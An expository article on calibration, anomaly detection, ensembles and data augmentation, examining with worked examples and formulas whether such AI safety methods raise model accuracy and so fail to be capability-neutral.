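# Uncertainty and Anomaly-Detection Methods That Also Raise Accuracy

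## What is measured, and what the claim of capability-neutrality says

Researchers in uncertainty estimation try to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers in anomaly detection try to make a model, or a monitor attached to it, flag inputs unlike anything in the training data. Both matter when people act on a model's output. A radiologist who reads scans with a model's help needs to know which scans the model is likely to get wrong, and a self-driving car should slow down when its camera picks up something unlike any training image.

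Some people who worry about long-term risks from AI count research on uncertainty and anomaly detection as safety research, and claim that it makes AI systems safer without much changing their general abilities. Several well-known methods from these areas also raise accuracy. Deep ensembles (2017) average the predicted probabilities of several networks, each trained from a different random start. AugMix (2019) blends several randomly altered versions of a training image and rewards consistent predictions. PixMix (2021) mixes training images with fractals and other structurally complex pictures. Outlier exposure (2019), which trains a network to be uncertain on unrelated inputs, is an exception because it often leaves accuracy flat or slightly lower. Whether these results count against the claim depends on what one measures and how strong the claim is.

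### A classifier and its confidence

Most of the early experiments concern image classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ and outputs a probability $p_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes, with the probabilities summing to 1. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, $\hat{y}$, and that probability is the confidence, $c = \max_k p_k(x)$. A photo that yields 0.92 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.03 for "fox" gives the prediction "dog" with confidence 0.92. Whether about 92% of predictions made with that confidence are correct has to be tested on labelled data.

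Accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the classifier gets right, and clean error is the share it gets wrong ("clean" because nobody has tampered with the images). The usual datasets are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have small photos in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 for measuring accuracy.

### Calibration and the Brier score

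Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, explain it with a weather forecast: if a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten occasions, it should rain on seven of them. They measure departures from this ideal with the root mean squared (RMS) calibration error,

$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{C}\left[\left(\mathbb{P}(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}$$

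where $Y$ is the true class and $C$ the confidence. For each level of confidence $c$, take the share of predictions at that level that are right, subtract $c$ and square the difference. Then average over all predictions and take the root. A finite test set seldom holds many predictions at exactly one confidence, so in practice researchers sort the predictions by confidence, cut the list into bins and compare average confidence with the share right inside each bin. Lower is better, and papers usually print an error of 0.09 as 9.

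The Brier score is older. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for grading weather forecasts, and it is simply the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_k(x_i)-y_{ik}\right)^2$$

Here $y_{ik}$ is 1 if input $i$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise. Some authors also divide by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

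A toy example shows how these numbers relate. Four imaginary classifiers each label the same 100 photos of cats and dogs. Three of them give identical answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and differ only in their confidence.

| Classifier | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: 99% on every photo | 90% | 9 | 0.196 |
| Flat: 90% on every photo | 90% | 0 | 0.180 |
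| Sorted: 100% on 50 photos (all right), 80% on the other 50 (40 right) | 90% | 0 | 0.160 |
| Coin flip: 50% on every photo | 50% | 0 | 0.500 |

The overconfident classifier is accurate but badly calibrated. A user who trusted its confidence would expect one mistake in a hundred photos but find ten. The flat classifier fixes that problem without changing any answers. The sorted classifier also identifies which half of the photos to check by hand, so its Brier score is lower than the flat classifier's, even though both have zero calibration error. The coin flip is perfectly calibrated too, but it is useless because its answers are no better than chance.

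The Brier score reflects both calibration and skill, whereas calibration is independent of skill. If the flat classifier improves to 95 right answers at 95% confidence, its Brier score falls from 0.180 to 0.095, but its calibration does not change. A better Brier score alone is therefore poor evidence that a method has improved a model's uncertainty estimates.

Real networks can also have similar accuracy but different calibration. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues found a clean error of 4.4% with ordinary training and 4.2% with Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The RMS calibration error was 6.4 with ordinary training and 12.5 with Mixup.

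### Anomaly detection

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes several kinds of unfamiliar-input detection by their set-ups. In novelty detection, all training data belong to one normal class. In open-set recognition, a model trains on some of a dataset's classes and is tested on all of them, and it must label the classes it has seen and flag the rest. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the anomalies typically come from a different dataset. In anomaly detection in the narrow sense, the training data may contain a few hidden abnormal examples. Researchers often use these names interchangeably, and here "anomaly detection" means OOD detection.

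In their survey, Salehi and colleagues describe OOD detection with many classes as both classifying familiar inputs correctly and detecting unfamiliar ones. Accurate classification is therefore part of the goal as the field defines it.

The simplest detector uses only the classifier and treats low confidence as a sign of an anomaly, with the anomaly score $s(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$. For example, the score is high if a network trained on animals and vehicles spreads its probability thinly over the classes when given a photograph of a house number. Hendrycks and colleagues tested detectors on their CIFAR and ImageNet models with seven sources of anomalies, including random noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers and photographs of scenes.

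The standard measure is the AUROC (the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms), which equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input:

$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}\left(s(x_{\text{anomaly}}) > s(x_{\text{normal}})\right)$$

with ties counting half. Chance is 50% and perfect detection is 100%. Only the ranking matters. Halve every confidence a model produces and its AUROC stays the same while its calibration collapses. Conversely, if the flat classifier from the cats-and-dogs case went on assigning 90% confidence to house numbers, it would have perfect calibration on cats and dogs and an AUROC of exactly 50%. Good calibration on familiar inputs does not bring good anomaly detection with it, nor the other way round.

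### Corruption robustness

Corruption robustness is accuracy on images that noise, blur, weather or compression has degraded. ImageNet-C, the benchmark for ImageNet, applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and CIFAR has matching versions. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average error over all of these. On CIFAR it is a plain error rate. On ImageNet, researchers by convention first divide the error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so an mCE of 78 means that the model's error is about 78% of AlexNet's, not that it gets 78% of the images wrong.

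Corrupting images worsens a network's calibration as well as its accuracy. In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 4.4% error on clean images and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 26.4. Its calibration error rose from 6.4 to 22.7 because its confidence did not fall in line with its accuracy.

This measure fits poorly with the others because it is itself a kind of accuracy. In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, a blog post for people who work on existential risk, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) still classify robustness as a safety problem. They reason that higher accuracy on familiar inputs does not necessarily bring robustness to unusual ones. Their example is Tesla, which had petabytes of task-specific data but had still not solved the problem when they wrote.

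### Capabilities externalities and the safety-capabilities balance

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) states the claim most fully. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a danger that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika also co-wrote the papers on outlier exposure and PixMix, two of the methods at issue.

They first define general capabilities as things like a model's accuracy on typical tasks, its decision-making in typical environments and its reasoning on typical problems. They then argue that more general capability has a mixed effect on safety. A smarter model can avoid more failures, but it can also do more damage if its goals are bad or if someone misuses it. They compare this with the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent need not be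 honest or kind.

Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety metric. She can build model B, which has a better safety score and the same general capabilities, or model C, which has a better safety score and greater general capabilities. Model B is plainly safer than A. It is hard to say whether model C is safer too, because general capabilities have mixed effects on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the rise in general capabilities from A to C a capabilities externality, borrowing the economists' word for a side effect that falls on others. They say that model C does not improve the safety-capabilities balance, meaning the relation between how safe a model is and how capable it is.

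They give examples of capability work that improves safety and of safety work that improves capability. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. Training language models on human preferences, often presented as work on human values, tends to make the models more capable, since users prefer smarter models.

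The example closest to this subject is truthfulness, which Hendrycks and Mazeika split into accuracy, calibration and honesty. They write that raising accuracy "clearly advances general capabilities", so a researcher who wants a clear gain in safety would do better to work on calibration and honesty. Woodside and Hendrycks say more directly that optimizing ordinary accuracy is optimizing general capabilities. By their definition, a calibration method that raises accuracy on ordinary images also raises capabilities. Anyone who defends the claim of capability-neutrality on these terms therefore cannot reply that benchmark accuracy was never a real capability.

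They advise researchers to measure how much a method improves its safety metric, such as the AUROC of an anomaly detector, and then to measure its effect on something correlated with general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or reward in Atari games. With both numbers, a researcher can say whether the method improved the balance between safety and capabilities. The choice of correlate has changed with the technology. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks also co-authored, refers to general knowledge and reasoning, but still describes the relation between safety benchmarks and general capabilities as unclear.

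### The weak claim and the strong claim

These writings make two different claims about safety methods. The weak claim is that a method improves safety more than capability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika describe as improving "a safety-capabilities ratio". The strong claim is that the method barely changes capability. Such a method is capability-neutral, meaning it has no appreciable capabilities externality. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the strong standard to "more precautious" researchers, who can report that their improvement is roughly orthogonal to general capabilities.

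The "ratio" is best read as a figure of speech, because AUROC points and accuracy points have no common unit, and dividing one by the other gives a number that changes with the choice of metric. Another of their phrases, that safety research should improve safety more than "it would have been improved by default", suggests a better reading based on comparison with a baseline. Let $a$ be accuracy and $s$ a safety metric on which higher is better, and let $g(a)$ be the safety score that ordinarily trained models of accuracy $a$ tend to reach. Suppose a method moves a model from $(a_0, s_0)$ to $(a_1, s_1)$. The two claims are then as follows.

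$$\text{Weak: } \; s_1 - s_0 > g(a_1) - g(a_0) \qquad\qquad \text{Strong: } \; s_1 > s_0 \;\text{ and }\; a_1 - a_0 \approx 0$$

Hendrycks and Mazeika give no such formulas, but their models fit them. Model B satisfies both conditions, while Model C satisfies neither because its safety improves no more than expected from its gain in capability.

The diagram leaves out everything between B and C, where much of the disagreement about particular methods lies. Suppose that, among ordinary models, each extra point of accuracy comes with about one extra point of AUROC. A method that adds one point of accuracy and six points of AUROC satisfies the weak claim because it beats the trend by five points, but it fails the strong claim because accuracy also rose. It is then correct to say both that the method "differentially" improves safety and that it advances capabilities.

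The strong standard is sometimes stated as advice and sometimes as a description. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, the series of posts that includes the essay by Woodside and Hendrycks, makes minimal capabilities externalities one of its three pillars. It says that once many people work on safety, they must take care that their research does not advance capabilities under a safety label. Woodside and Hendrycks likewise write that externalities "should be minimal" for research areas at scale, and say they chose areas where researchers can avoid them. One can fully accept the advice and still doubt that a given area follows it, and experiments can test only the description.

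### The questionnaire for outlier exposure

An appendix to Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper contains the "x-risk sheet", a questionnaire of fifteen questions that researchers can fill in for a paper of their own. Some questions call for prose and others have a box to tick. Question 9 asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and question 10 invites the researchers to play devil's advocate against themselves. Question 8 is a tick box for methods that trade off strongly against capability, on the ground that companies under competitive pressure are unlikely to adopt them. Question 12 is a tick box for work that improves or facilitates any of a long list of general goals, including prediction, classification, efficiency, reasoning and planning. Question 14 is for work in which safety advances along with, or because of, other capabilities. Together, questions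 8 and 14 leave a rather narrow range of methods that would get neither tick.

The appendix includes completed sheets for five papers, one of them the outlier-exposure paper. The answer to question 9 there runs through four points:

1. The work introduces no fundamentally new machine-learning techniques.
2. Anomaly detection is "a downstream task that mostly does not affect general capabilities".
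3. The field might one day lead to better active learning, but active learning based on uncertainty is not at present very powerful.
4. Researchers can get the benefits of curriculum learning, which means choosing the order in which a model meets its training examples, by other routes.

From this Hendrycks and Mazeika conclude that the work improves the safety-capabilities balance.

Active learning is the one exception that Hendrycks and Mazeika take seriously. In ordinary training, people label a large set of examples and the model learns from all of them. In uncertainty-based active learning, the model first learns from a few labelled examples. An algorithm then picks out the unlabelled examples on which the model is least certain, people label those, and the cycle repeats. With better uncertainty estimates, the algorithm picks fewer examples that the model already handles, so the model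 becomes more accurate with the same number of labels. Better uncertainty estimates would then directly improve capability. In response to the devil's-advocate question, Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that their research could contribute to general capabilities if this kind of active learning greatly improved them.

They still leave the box at question 12 empty, for two reasons. First, there had been little crossover between the fields by 2022. Second, their aims differ, since anomaly detection is mainly about unknown unknowns (inputs of a kind nobody planned for), while active learning is mainly about known unknowns (familiar kinds of input that are still hard for the model).

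The answer consists entirely of argument and gives no accuracy figure, though in the body of the same paper Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to measure accuracy. The questionnaire's rules allow this. In their guidance for question 9, they write that a simple way to show an improved balance is "to argue" that the work improves safety and has no appreciable externalities. Of the five completed sheets, only the one for adversarial training, which trains networks on deliberately misleading inputs, cites an effect on accuracy in its answer to question 9. That effect is a loss, and the sheet gives no number for it.

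The argument depends mostly on its second point, which is also weaker than it looks. "Downstream" suggests a task that uses what a model has learned without changing it. That fits a detector that only reads a finished classifier's confidence. Outlier exposure, however, changes the classifier's training by adding unrelated images on which the network has to spread its probability evenly over the classes. The same weights then serve for both classification and detection, so calling detection "downstream" doesn't rule out a change in accuracy, up or down. The sheet covers only the indirect channel, in which ideas from anomaly detection help another line of research, and omits the direct channel, in which the method changes the accuracy of the network it trains.

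The PixMix paper, which both men co-wrote, already included a measurement of the direct channel that would have helped their case. In its comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, outlier exposure has slightly higher clean error than ordinary training.

### "Differentially improves safety metrics"

Hendrycks, Zou and their colleagues advertise PixMix's direct channel, introducing the method as one that improves many safety measures at once "in addition to accuracy". On ImageNet they report a clean error of 22.6%, against 23.9% for the standard baseline. In an appendix on broader impacts, they write that PixMix "differentially improves safety metrics" and could therefore have various beneficial effects.

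The appendix is compatible with the results only if "differentially" is read as the weak claim. That claim may well be true, and the size of the safety gains makes it plausible, but the authors don't calculate how much an accuracy gain of 1.3 points would have improved calibration or anomaly detection by itself. The safety measures improved by larger numbers than accuracy did, but this can't replace that calculation because the numbers are on different scales.

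PixMix came out before the x-risk paper, so there was no questionnaire to fill in at the time. Question 12 lists improved classification, and question 14 concerns work that advances safety along with other capabilities. A strict reader would tick both boxes for PixMix. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that individual answers are not decisive, and ticking both would not refute the weak claim.

### What would confirm or refute each version

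To test the strong claim for a single method, researchers can train the same network with and without the method, using the same data and equal compute, repeat this with several random starts, and compare clean error. The claim fails if the method reliably raises accuracy, but holds if the difference is negligible or accuracy drops, since an externality is by definition an increase.

Hendrycks and Mazeika write of "appreciable", "substantial" and "minimal" externalities but set no threshold for how large a rise in accuracy counts. Any threshold should exceed sampling error. The standard error is about 0.2 points both for a measured error of 4.4% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images and for an error near 24% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A difference of one or two tenths of a point between single training runs is therefore no evidence of a real improvement, but a gain of more than a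 full point on ImageNet is hard to attribute to chance in the selection of test images. A fair comparison also requires equal compute. Training an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much compute as training one, so the ensemble should be compared with a single network given the same total.

Testing the weak claim takes more data, because it requires an estimate of the trend $g$. One test is to plot a safety metric against accuracy for many ordinary models and check whether a model that uses the method lies above the trend line. Hendrycks and Mazeika include such a plot for anomaly detection on ImageNet to support their view that progress without substantial externalities is possible. Another test is to compare two models of equal accuracy, only one of which used the method. The weak claim holds for that method and metric if the safety gain persists, but if the gain vanishes,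 the method was an indirect way of building model C.

The choice of metric can determine in advance whether a method looks capability-neutral, because some metrics improve with accuracy. The Brier score falls whenever a model gets more answers right at suitable confidence, so a lower Brier score cannot by itself support the weak claim. Calibration error can also fall because accuracy rises. The overconfident classifier is right on 90 photos out of 100 at 99% confidence. If a better training recipe makes it right on 99 at the same confidence, its calibration error drops from 9 to 0 percentage points only because its accuracy rose. Corruption robustness overlaps with accuracy even more directly, since a model that recognises more clean images will often recognise more blurred ones.

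Claims about a whole area of research need a different kind of evidence. One method that raises AUROC at constant accuracy proves that neutral progress is possible, but showing that anomaly detection "mostly" leaves capabilities unchanged requires a broad sample of methods. Likewise, PixMix refutes the strong claim for PixMix but not for other methods.

None of these experiments would detect the indirect channel. To find out whether better uncertainty estimates have contributed to capabilities through active learning or some other route, one has to look at what later systems used. The strong claim would be doubtful if developers had used anomaly-detection or calibration techniques to choose training data, or to decide which of a model's answers to keep, and had got markedly more capable models that way. Hendrycks and Mazeika saw little of this in 2022.

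## Theory: when better uncertainty must, may or cannot change accuracy

A method can change a model's accuracy only if it can change the model's answers. An anomaly detector that only uses a finished classifier's confidence leaves every label as it was, so testing the strong claim for it requires no experiment. Retraining the network, or averaging it with others, produces new predictions, so accuracy can rise or fall.

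### Temperature scaling

A network's last layer gives each class $k$ a score $z_k$, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before that step:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number $T$, which keeps them in the same order, so the top class and the accuracy don't change. A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. If a model gives a photo probabilities of 0.92 for "dog", 0.05 for "cat" and 0.03 for "fox", setting $T=2$ changes them to 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13, and the answer is still "dog".

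Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made the method popular in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They chose $T$ on labelled images held out from training and measured the expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy instead of the squared gap. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the calibration error fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. The strong claim is true of this method, at least for a given network.

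More flexible corrections don't guarantee that the top answer stays the same. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which replaces the logits $\mathbf{z}$ with $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}$, so the new score for "dog" can depend on the old scores for every class. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only correction of this form that never changes the top answer, apart from adding the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change the softmax probabilities.

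Histogram binning can change answers too. It groups past predictions by the probability they gave to a class and replaces that probability with the frequency observed in the group. Imagine 100 photos to which a classifier gives a 45% probability of "cat", when 60 of them are cats and the rest dogs. The classifier answers "dog" and gets 40 right. Binning raises the probability to 60%, so the classifier now answers "cat" and gets 60 right, a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, however, binning tended to change predictions for the worse. Binning and matrix scaling are both post-hoc methods, which leave the network's weights unchanged, so post-hoc methods are not always capability-neutral.

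Temperature scaling doesn't change any answers, so accuracy stays the same, but with three or more classes it can change how photos rank by confidence. Suppose one photo has probabilities of 64%, 18% and 18%, and another has 60%, 39% and 1%. The first has the higher confidence, but at $T=2$ its confidence drops to 49% and the second's drops to 52%, so their order reverses. A new temperature can therefore raise or lower the AUROC of a detector that relies on confidence.

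The guarantee also covers only the top answer. Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often have them draw each token at random from the model's probabilities. The temperature then affects which tokens are drawn, so it can change the accuracy of the sampled answers. Mattei and Loureiro also give a two-token model in which raising the temperature at each step makes the whole text less varied over part of the temperature range.

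### What a lower Brier score can mean

With two classes, one can treat "the answer is right" as the event that the confidence forecasts. Group the predictions so that group $k$ holds a share $w_k$ of them, all with confidence $c_k$, and a fraction $q_k$ of its answers are right. A right answer has a squared error of $(1-c_k)^2$ and a wrong one $c_k^2$. The average for the group is

$$q_k(1-c_k)^2+(1-q_k)c_k^2 \;=\; c_k^2-2c_kq_k+q_k \;=\; (c_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k)$$

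where the last step adds and subtracts $q_k^2$. Averaging over the groups gives

$$B=\underbrace{\sum_k w_k(c_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}}+\underbrace{\sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

With two classes, the $K$-class Brier score counts this squared error once per class, so it equals $2B$. The calibration term is the squared RMS calibration error. The refinement term is what remains after perfectly recalibrating the confidences. *Calibeating* (2022) defines it as the lowest Brier score achievable by giving each group a new label.

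*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) takes the algebra one step further, and the extra step brings accuracy into view. The overall share of right answers is the accuracy, $a=\sum_k w_kq_k$, and the refinement term equals

$$\sum_k w_k\,q_k(1-q_k)=a(1-a)-\sum_k w_k(q_k-a)^2$$

Forecasters call the last sum the resolution. It is large when the confidence separates answers that are probably right from answers that are probably wrong. The classifiers that labelled 100 photos of cats and dogs show each part at work:

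| Classifier | Calibration | $a(1-a)$ | Resolution | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident: 90 right, 99% on every photo | 0.0081 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0981 |
| Flat: 90 right, 90% on every photo | 0 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.0900 |
| Sorted: 90 right, 100% on half and 80% on half | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.0800 |
| Improved flat: 95 right, 95% on every photo | 0 | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0475 |

The flat classifier scores lower than the overconfident one because of better calibration, and the sorted classifier scores lower than the flat one because of better refinement. The improved flat classifier also has a better refinement term, but only because it gets more photos right. Calibration has a surprisingly small effect here, since a nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy adds 0.0081 to the score, while five more right answers lower it by 0.0425.

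*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends the split of a score into calibration and resolution to any finite number of classes. The link to accuracy is looser with more than two classes, because the score also depends on how a model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes.

The split also shows how temperature scaling can raise accuracy indirectly. It leaves each network's accuracy unchanged but can affect which network developers choose to use. Developers commonly stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest, and that loss mixes calibration with refinement. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) reports that the two do not reach their best values at the same time, so stopping at the lowest loss is a compromise. It recommends training for refinement alone and repairing the calibration afterwards. Guo and colleagues had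 seen the same conflict on CIFAR-100, where their network's probabilities got worse late in training while its test error fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who couldn't repair the probabilities might keep the earlier network, but one who can apply temperature scaling has good reason to keep the later one, which is two percentage points more accurate.

### Averaging guarantees a better squared error

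Let the $m$ networks of a deep ensemble give the true class of one photo the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$, with mean $\bar p$, and again take two classes. Write each network's error as $1-p_i=(1-\bar p)+(\bar p-p_i)$, square it and average over the networks. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from a mean sum to zero, which leaves

$$\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i}(1-p_i)^2}_{\text{members' mean squared error}}=\underbrace{(1-\bar p)^2}_{\text{ensemble's squared error}}+\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_{i}(p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{variance of the members}}$$

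Because variance is never negative, the ensemble's squared error is never higher than its members' average squared error, and it is lower whenever their predictions differ.

Suppose three networks give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.22. The ensemble's average probability is 0.6, so its squared error is 0.16, which is lower than the mean by 0.06, the variance of the three probabilities. Two of the three networks classify the example correctly, for a mean accuracy of two thirds. The ensemble also classifies it correctly, so averaging improves both squared error and accuracy here.

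Now let the probabilities be 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1. The mean squared error is 0.405. The average probability is 0.4 and the ensemble's squared error is 0.36, which is again an improvement. But 0.4 is below one half, so the ensemble gives the wrong answer although two of its three members are right. One very confident mistake has outweighed two hesitant right answers. (A majority vote would have got this photo right.)

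Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) and complain that people often wrongly cite it as the reason all ensembles work. The identity holds for squared error when the members' predictions are simply averaged. They derive similar identities for several other losses, including the log loss that most classifiers train on, each with a suitable way of combining the members. No such identity exists for the count of right and wrong answers, where whether disagreement helps depends on which label is correct.

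Adding members to an ensemble can also improve log loss without improving accuracy. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) proves that an extra member never raises the expected loss if the loss is convex and the members are interchangeable, as networks that differ only in their random starts are. Squared error and log loss are convex, but classification error is not. Under some further conditions, the paper shows that adding members eventually makes the ensemble more likely to classify an example correctly if a very large ensemble would get it right, and less likely if a very large ensemble would get it wrong. Mattei and Garreau illustrate this with a network that tells melanomas from harmless growths, using copies with randomly chosen units switched off as the members. As the ensemble grew, log loss fell steadily but overall accuracy followed no clear pattern.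 Accuracy rose on the images that the large ensemble classified correctly and fell on the others.

Voting has a similar weakness. Imagine three networks that each mislabel 20 of 100 photos of cats and dogs. If no two networks mislabel the same photo, the majority is always right. But if the mistakes fall on only 30 photos, with two networks wrong on each, the majority mislabels all 30. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, note that the majority's error rate can be up to twice the members' average. They prove that voting never does worse than the average member if the ensemble is "competent", which roughly means that close votes are right at least as often as they are wrong, however broadly "close" is defined. The condition held in every task they checked, including a five-network deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, so voting seems rarely to do worse than the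 average member in practice.

In theory, the proportional cut in error from a competent ensemble also cannot exceed the rate at which two members disagree divided by their average error rate. If networks that are wrong on 10% of photos disagree on only 2%, voting can cut the error by at most a fifth, to 8%. The theory thus gives good reason to expect deep ensembles to raise accuracy, but the size of the gain depends on how real networks' mistakes overlap.

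### Why an average of calibrated models is underconfident

An average of well-calibrated networks is generally not well calibrated, and the variance in the ensemble identity explains why.

If a forecast of $p$ is calibrated, its average squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ for a 70% forecast. Call this the implied error. Let $V$ be the variance of the probabilities given by an ensemble's members, averaged over all inputs. Using the members' mean probability $\bar p$ as the forecast lowers the actual squared error by $V$ relative to the members' average. It also raises the implied error by $V$, because $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ equals the members' average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ plus the variance of the $p_i$. Calibrated members have equal actual and implied errors on average, so the ensemble's actual error is $2V$ below its implied error. The ensemble is therefore underconfident, meaning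 that it is right more often than its confidence suggests.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020) derive this result for two-class classifiers in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) obtains the same factor of two for a wide range of forecasts. Forecasters had reached the qualitative point by 2010, when Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average of different calibrated probability forecasts is never calibrated, as *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recounts.

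Averaging two calibrated networks can raise accuracy while making calibration worse. Suppose one network classifies half of a set of cat and dog photos correctly with 100% confidence and gives each class 50% on the rest, while a second does the same with the halves swapped. Both are perfectly calibrated, and each is right on 75% of the photos on average if ties are broken at random. Their average gives the true class 75% on every photo, so averaging raises accuracy to 100% but leaves confidence at 75%.

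Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, show that this conflict is general. They use a loose standard of calibration, which a model meets if its average confidence equals its accuracy. A network's probability for the ensemble's answer can't exceed its probability for its own top answer, so averaging the networks' probabilities can't raise average confidence above that of the members. If the members are calibrated, their average confidence equals their average accuracy. An ensemble of calibrated networks that is more accurate than its average member must therefore be underconfident.

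Networks are usually overconfident, so averaging their predictions helps by lowering their confidence. But Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging made calibration worse when the members were already underconfident. In one test on CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 4.9% for single models and 9.1% for their ensemble. To correct this, they average the predictions first and then fit one temperature to the result.

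The order of temperature scaling and averaging also matters for accuracy. Scaling the finished average doesn't change the ensemble's predictions, but scaling each member before averaging changes how much that member influences the average, which can change the prediction when the top classes are close. Wu and Gales tested both orders on CIFAR-100 with an ensemble of small networks. Scaling after averaging cut the expected calibration error from 11.6% to 2.2% and left accuracy at 49.20%. Scaling before averaging cut the error only to 3.2%, with accuracy at 49.17%. That difference in accuracy is far too small to matter, but it shows that temperature scaling can change accuracy when applied to the members of an ensemble before averaging.

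### Augmentation as training on a neighbourhood

AugMix and PixMix work by altering the training images. In ordinary training, a network $f$ minimises its average loss $\ell$ on the $n$ training examples:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

This loss depends on the network's behaviour at those $n$ points and nowhere else. *mixup* (2017), the paper that introduced Mixup, builds on an alternative that Chapelle and colleagues proposed in 2000 under the name of vicinal risk minimisation. It replaces each example with a neighbourhood $\nu_i$, a distribution over altered images $\tilde x$ and labels $\tilde y$:

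$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\sim\nu_i}\Big[\ell\big(f(\tilde x),\tilde y\big)\Big]$$

With ordinary augmentation, the neighbourhood of a dog photo might contain shifted and slightly darker copies, all labelled "dog". With Mixup, it contains blends of the photo with other photos, with mixed labels such as 70% "dog" and 30% "cat".

The second formula does not involve uncertainty, so there is no reason to expect it to affect only the uncertainty estimates. If the altered images resemble variations that occur in test images, and their labels are right, the network in effect gets more data and will probably become more accurate. A badly chosen neighbourhood makes it less accurate. For example, if handwritten 6s are turned upside down but still labelled "6", the network learns to misread 9s.

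Calibration and accuracy need not change together either. Mixup trains a network to divide its probability between two classes, but each test photo belongs to only one. Rahaman and Thiery found that networks trained with Mixup are typically underconfident. That could explain the high calibration error that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for Mixup on CIFAR-10.

This account does not fit outlier exposure well, because the extra training images are meant to be far from every class. Learning to be unsure about such images does not obviously help or hurt a network's ability to tell cats from dogs.

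### Accuracy on the questions a model answers

Confidence estimates also let a model abstain. Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 100 photos right, and a developer has it withhold answers on the 20 photos where its confidence is lowest. If 12 of its 20 mistakes are among those photos, it gets 72 of the remaining 80 right. Its accuracy on the photos it answers is 90%, although the underlying model has not changed.

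*SelectiveNet* (2019) credits the idea of letting a model abstain, now called selective classification, to Chow in 1957. Researchers report the share of inputs answered, called coverage, and the error on those inputs. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), which applies abstention to language models, credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with the standard account of the trade-off between the two. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) added abstention to networks that had already been trained. On ImageNet they could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, a top-5 error of 2% while answering almost 60% of the test images. Top-5 error counts an answer as right if the true class is among the model's five most probable. SelectiveNet instead trains the network to abstain, which changes the weights, so its accuracy over all inputs could also change.

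The gain from abstaining depends on resolution, which calibration alone doesn't provide. Declining 20 of 100 photos at random would remove four mistakes on average, leaving 64 right out of 80, the same 80% accuracy as before. The flat cats-and-dogs classifier is perfectly calibrated but can't choose which photos to decline any better than at random, while the sorted one can decline its doubtful half and get every remaining photo right.

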